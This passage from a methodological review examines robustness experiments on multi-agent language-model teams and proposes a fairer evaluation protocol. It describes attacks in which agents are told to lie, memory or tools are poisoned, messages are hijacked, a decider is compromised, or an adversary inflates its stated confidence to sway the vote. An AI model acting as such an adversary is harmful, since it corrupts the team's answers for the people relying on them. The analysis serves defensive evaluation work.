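Lastly, an experimenter can collect votes before or after the agents talk. In *The Consensus Trap*, discussion made voting much less accurate for one model and more accurate for others. Comparing a vote taken after discussion with an agent that answered alone therefore measures the combined effect of the discussion and the decision rule. An experimenter could separate the two effects by recording answers before and after discussion and applying each rule to both sets.

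### The claim of 85.7% fault tolerance

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report reliable answers from teams in which six of the seven agents are faulty, far beyond the classical Byzantine limit of one third. The details of the experiment support a much narrower conclusion, so the result does not remove most of the concern about adversarial majorities.

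In the pilot experiment, honest agents ran on GPT-4o mini and faulty agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. Both got the same prompt, which asked them to solve the problem as a helpful assistant, with no instruction to mislead anyone. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model answered well and the weaker one answered badly.

The pilot compares these teams with "traditional agents", whose responses the researchers supplied directly. The results below are for school mathematics across seven network layouts.

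| Team | Faulty agents | Agents right at the start | Rounds the team got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional agents | 2 of 7 (3 in one layout) | 57–71% | 100% |
| Language-model agents | 6 of 7 | 63–71% | 70–90% |

The language-model teams had two or three times as many nominally faulty agents as the traditional teams, but began with about the same proportion of right answers. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the six faulty ones must have been right on 57% to 67% of the questions. The two kinds of team therefore faced problems of similar difficulty, and the traditional agents did better. Zheng and colleagues also report that traditional teams collapse with more than two or three faulty members, as one would expect if those members are always wrong.

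The proposed method, CP-WBFT, weights answers by confidence. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break ties. Either the agent states its own confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, or a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations.

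With stated confidence and six faulty agents, teams got 90–100% of rounds right on mathematics, 50–70% on commonsense questions and 20–40% on a test of whether requests are safe to answer. With the classifier, they got 100% on all three tasks in every layout.

In the classifier tests, exactly one seventh of the initial answers were right, as would happen if the honest agent, Llama 3.1, were right on all ten questions and all six copies of the older Llama 3 were wrong on all ten. In that case, the number of faulty agents hardly matters, because extra copies of a wrong answer don't raise its average confidence. As expected, the method also scored 100% with 14 faulty agents out of 15. Each test only measures whether the classifiers assigned higher confidence to Llama 3.1's answers than to Llama 3's on ten chosen questions.

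The classifiers might have done so without recognising right answers. If they gave Llama 3.1 higher scores whatever it answered, the method would be perfect on questions where that model is always right. The commonsense results hint at something like this. In the paper's best listed configurations, the classifiers rank a right answer above a wrong one from the same model at most 72% of the time. At that rate, ten successes out of ten would happen about 4% of the time.

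Ten questions are also very few. Even if they had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

The experiment supports the claim that confidence can pick out one strong model among several weaker ones when all of them are trying to be right, but it provides little evidence about adversaries. If the decision rule uses stated confidence, an adversary could write 1.00 beside its wrong answer, and one such agent might be enough to win. The classifier is harder to fool, but it works only if the operator can read every agent's activations, and an agent misled by a planted document may look confident too.

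### Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents at shares of 20 to 80%

*Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wide range of attack shares with a more openly hostile attack. Its system, DMoA, has a pool of agents with different roles and tools. At each step, a small trained network called a router chooses which agents to run, and their responses go to the agents chosen for the next step. A summarizer agent reads the latest responses and either writes the final answer or asks for another step.

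In the attack described in the ninth part of the paper's appendix B, the experimenters randomly replace 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the agents with ones told to "answer a lie" to the question. They leave the questions and "the aggregation protocol" unchanged, and measure average accuracy across the benchmarks before and after. That part lists no separate rule for any attack share, and DMoA's answer comes from the summarizer. Going by this description, the accuracy curve should not include a switch from voting to a single decider. The curve also isn't evidence about majority voting, because the summarizer is an exposed decision agent.

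The paper plots the results for each share but does not give the numbers in the text. Its main discussion of robustness does not break the results down by share. In that discussion, fixed teams lose 6.5% to 12.7% in accuracy, other adaptive systems lose less than 5%, and DMoA loses slightly.

DMoA could be robust for several reasons, and the test doesn't separate them. One is that the router may avoid the adversaries. In one of the paper's configurations, four agents from a pool of ten run at each step. If 60% of the pool is adversarial, the adversarial share among the agents that run could be anywhere from zero to 100%, because the pool has four honest agents and six adversaries. The training signal doesn't guarantee that the router will choose well. It favours agents whose text has low entropy, meaning that the model gave most of the probability to a few possible next words, and an adversary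 that writes fluently might also produce such text.

The summarizer may also reject bad answers or solve the problem itself. It is unclear from the description whether the summarizer can be among the replaced agents. This matters because, when 80% of the agents have been replaced, an honest summarizer is a very different defence from one that is probably compromised.

The adversaries may also not follow the instruction to lie. The instruction comes from an earlier test on multiple-choice questions, and it is less clear what counts as a lie when the task is to write a program. It doesn't give the adversaries a shared wrong answer to aim for, so their wrong answers may differ.

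To find the cause, Wu and colleagues could record how many adversaries run at each step, then give the same responses to a majority vote and to the summarizer. Plotting the score of a single unattacked agent on the graph would also help. With the main model, gpt-oss-120b, that agent averages 74.2% on the nine benchmarks and an unattacked DMoA averages 89.4%. A team that averages below 74.2% under attack does worse than the single agent.

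### What an attack share of 60% can mean

Zheng and colleagues call agents malicious when they run on a weaker model, whereas Wu and colleagues instruct their adversarial agents to lie. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Swarms for Autonomous Grid Security in Industrial IoT* (2026) uses a third definition, in which compromised agents vote at random. Its system stays above 95% accuracy with 30% of agents compromised, but according to the paper, coordinated attackers might do more harm. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy in the running example under five definitions.

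| Behaviour of the "adversarial" agents | 1 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer | 0.819 | 0.512 | 0 | 0 |
| Work out an answer and report the opposite | 0.850 | 0.654 | 0.346 | 0.150 |
| Follow the attack instruction half the time | 0.881 | 0.773 | 0.617 | 0.456 |
| Vote at random | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.725 | 0.613 |
| Try to be right but succeed only 60% of the time | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.815 | 0.752 |

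At an attack share of 60%, the vote's accuracy ranges from 0 to 0.815. In the last row, it is still slightly more accurate than a single honest agent. A study that plots accuracy against the nominal share should therefore also report how often the adversarial agents gave a wrong answer and how often they gave the same wrong answer. When there are more than two options, the second rate matters as much as the first.

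The result also depends on how the experimenter raises the attack share. Replacing two of five honest agents with adversaries leaves three honest agents and an attack share of 40%, and the vote scores 0.512. Adding two adversaries to five honest agents makes a team of seven with an attack share of 29%. At least four of the five honest agents must then be right, and the vote scores 0.737.

Adding adversaries also favours a designated decider, because the decider is never replaced. If adversaries instead replace agents chosen at random, the decider may be one of them. An experiment that always spares the decider assumes that this agent can be trusted, which an operator would have to ensure.

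Team size can also confuse comparisons between attack levels. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) tested an attack on one agent in conversations that ended with a majority vote. The attack succeeded less often as the researchers added up to 100 other agents. But when they increased the team from three agents to 15 and kept one third of it on the attacked model, the attack succeeded more often.

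The two results are compatible because the attack share shrinks towards 1% in the first test but stays at 33% in the second. A vote without discussion produces the second result whenever honest agents are right less than 75% of the time on two-option questions, because the breaking point is then below one third. Persuasion during the conversation could also produce it. The claim that larger teams are safer is therefore incomplete without a statement of what stays fixed as the team grows.

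### Accuracy and attack success rate

Ranking decision rules by attack success rate instead of accuracy can reverse their order. In the running example with one adversary, the vote is slightly more accurate than an isolated honest agent. *MADBench* measures attack success as the share of correct answers that the attack turns wrong, which is $(0.942-0.819)/0.942 = 13\%$ for the vote. The rate for the isolated agent is zero because it gives the same answers with or without the attack, so its errors on a fifth of the questions are not counted.

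*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* scores an untargeted attack by how far the final answer is from the correct one, and a targeted attack by whether that answer matches the one the attacker chose. A defence that changes the attacker's chosen answer to another wrong answer therefore defeats a targeted attack without making the team more accurate.

The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. Averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, STAR lowered the success rate of cooperative attacks by 48 points but raised accuracy by only 39. The nine-point gap comes from wrong answers that did not count as successes for the attacker.

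In *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accuracy and attack success are even less closely related, because the definition of success depends on the attack. A poisoned-tool attack, for instance, succeeds if an honest agent takes the action the attacker wanted. Without a defence, accuracy and attack success add up to 103.9% for memory poisoning and 91.6% for hijacked messages, so neither can be used in place of the other.

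Shi and colleagues also count a team as right if at least half of its agents are right, so a team of eight gets full credit for a four-to-four tie. In a version of the running example with five honest agents and three adversaries, this scoring gives 0.737. For the same ballots, settling ties with a coin toss gives 0.532, and requiring a strict majority gives 0.328.

### How many questions a comparison needs

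For a system that is right on a fraction $p$ of $n$ independently drawn questions, the usual 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. At 50% accuracy and 100 questions, this is about 10 points each way. It takes roughly 400 questions to halve that, and nearly 1,100 to bring it down to three points.

Published tests often have fewer questions than they appear to. *ST-EVO* (2026), which evaluates a method for rearranging agent networks on the same nine benchmarks as DMoA, lists 282,906 medical questions but only 153 from MMLU. With 153 questions, an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. In one of its tables, GPTSwarm beats a random network on MMLU by 83.6% to 82.7%, a difference of about one question, while using almost four times as many tokens.

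Repeating a run doesn't show how much the results would vary with other questions. Wu and colleagues ran DMoA five times and found a standard deviation of 0.19 points on MMLU, but that measures only how much the results vary when the same system answers the same questions again. For 153 questions at 91% accuracy, the interval for variation across questions is 4.5 points each way.

Comparing two rules on the same questions helps, because questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If one rule alone is right on $b$ questions and the other alone on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its interval extends

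$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

on either side. With one adversary in the running example, the vote alone is right on 10.2% of questions and the isolated honest agent alone on 8.3%. The true difference is 1.9 points. On 100 shared questions the interval is 8.4 points each way, compared with 10.9 if each rule gets its own 100. Shrinking it to 1.9 points would take about 1,900 shared questions, or 3,200 for each rule separately. Few studies in this area could detect so small a difference, so it is usually safer to call the two rules tied at that attack share.

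### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair experiment can use fewer answers by testing many rules on the same ones. For a team of five, the experimenter can record two independent answers from each agent to each question, one under honest instructions and one under attack instructions with a common target. These ten answers are enough to assemble all 32 possible line-ups of honest and adversarial agents. Generating every line-up afresh would take 160 answers per question.

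1. Fix the questions, models, prompts, roles and team size before the test, and use separate questions to train or tune any rule.
2. Record the ten answers with their reasoning. Report how often the attacked agents gave a wrong answer and how often they gave the target.
3. Apply every rule at every attack share from zero to 100%, including shares at which it seems bound to fail. Average over all the line-ups with the same number of adversaries.
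4. Reuse the recorded answers for votes, weights and isolated deciders. An exposed decider needs a new call for each line-up but can read the same recorded messages. Debates and turn-taking need new runs, since each message depends on the ones before it.
5. Test the decider when it is honest, when it is a random member and when it is compromised. An operator who trusts the agent with probability $t$ can then combine the honest and compromised results in the proportions $t$ and $1-t$.
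6. Include one honest agent working alone, and the same agent with the whole team's budget.
7. State what each rule knows about the number and identity of the adversaries. Report accuracy, the rate of target answers and the tokens used.
8. Calculate intervals for the differences between rules on the same questions. When resampling, draw whole questions and keep all their line-ups together, because 32 line-ups of one question are not 32 independent tests.

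The random decider serves much the same purpose as the random pruning that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline, which is to test whether a selection method is more useful than a random choice. They found that removing parts of a team at random often preserved accuracy about as well as methods designed for pruning did at the same pruning rate.

The protocol would produce these accuracies for the running example. A dash marks an impossible line-up, such as one with an honest member among five adversaries.

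| Rule | 0 adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.942 | 0.819 | 0.512 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated decider, honest | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | – |
| Isolated decider, random member | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Isolated decider, compromised | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote among agents known to be honest | 0.942 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 0.800 | – |
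| One honest agent outside the team | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| The same outside agent, voting over five answers | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 |

Coin tosses settle ties in the vote among honest agents, and the last row assumes that the five answers have independent errors. The honest decider matches the outside agent because it ignores its team. A decider exposed to the other agents' messages would probably not match it, and the gap between those two rows would measure how much reading the messages helped or hurt.

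With 500 questions, the lead of the honest decider over the vote would come out roughly as follows, in percentage points.

| Adversarial agents | Honest decider minus vote | 95% interval, each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | −1.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | +28.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | +80.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | +80.0 | 3.5 |

The vote clearly does better with no adversaries, and the honest decider clearly does better with two or more. At one adversary the interval includes zero, so an experiment of this size could narrow the crossover share to 20% or 40% but not determine which.
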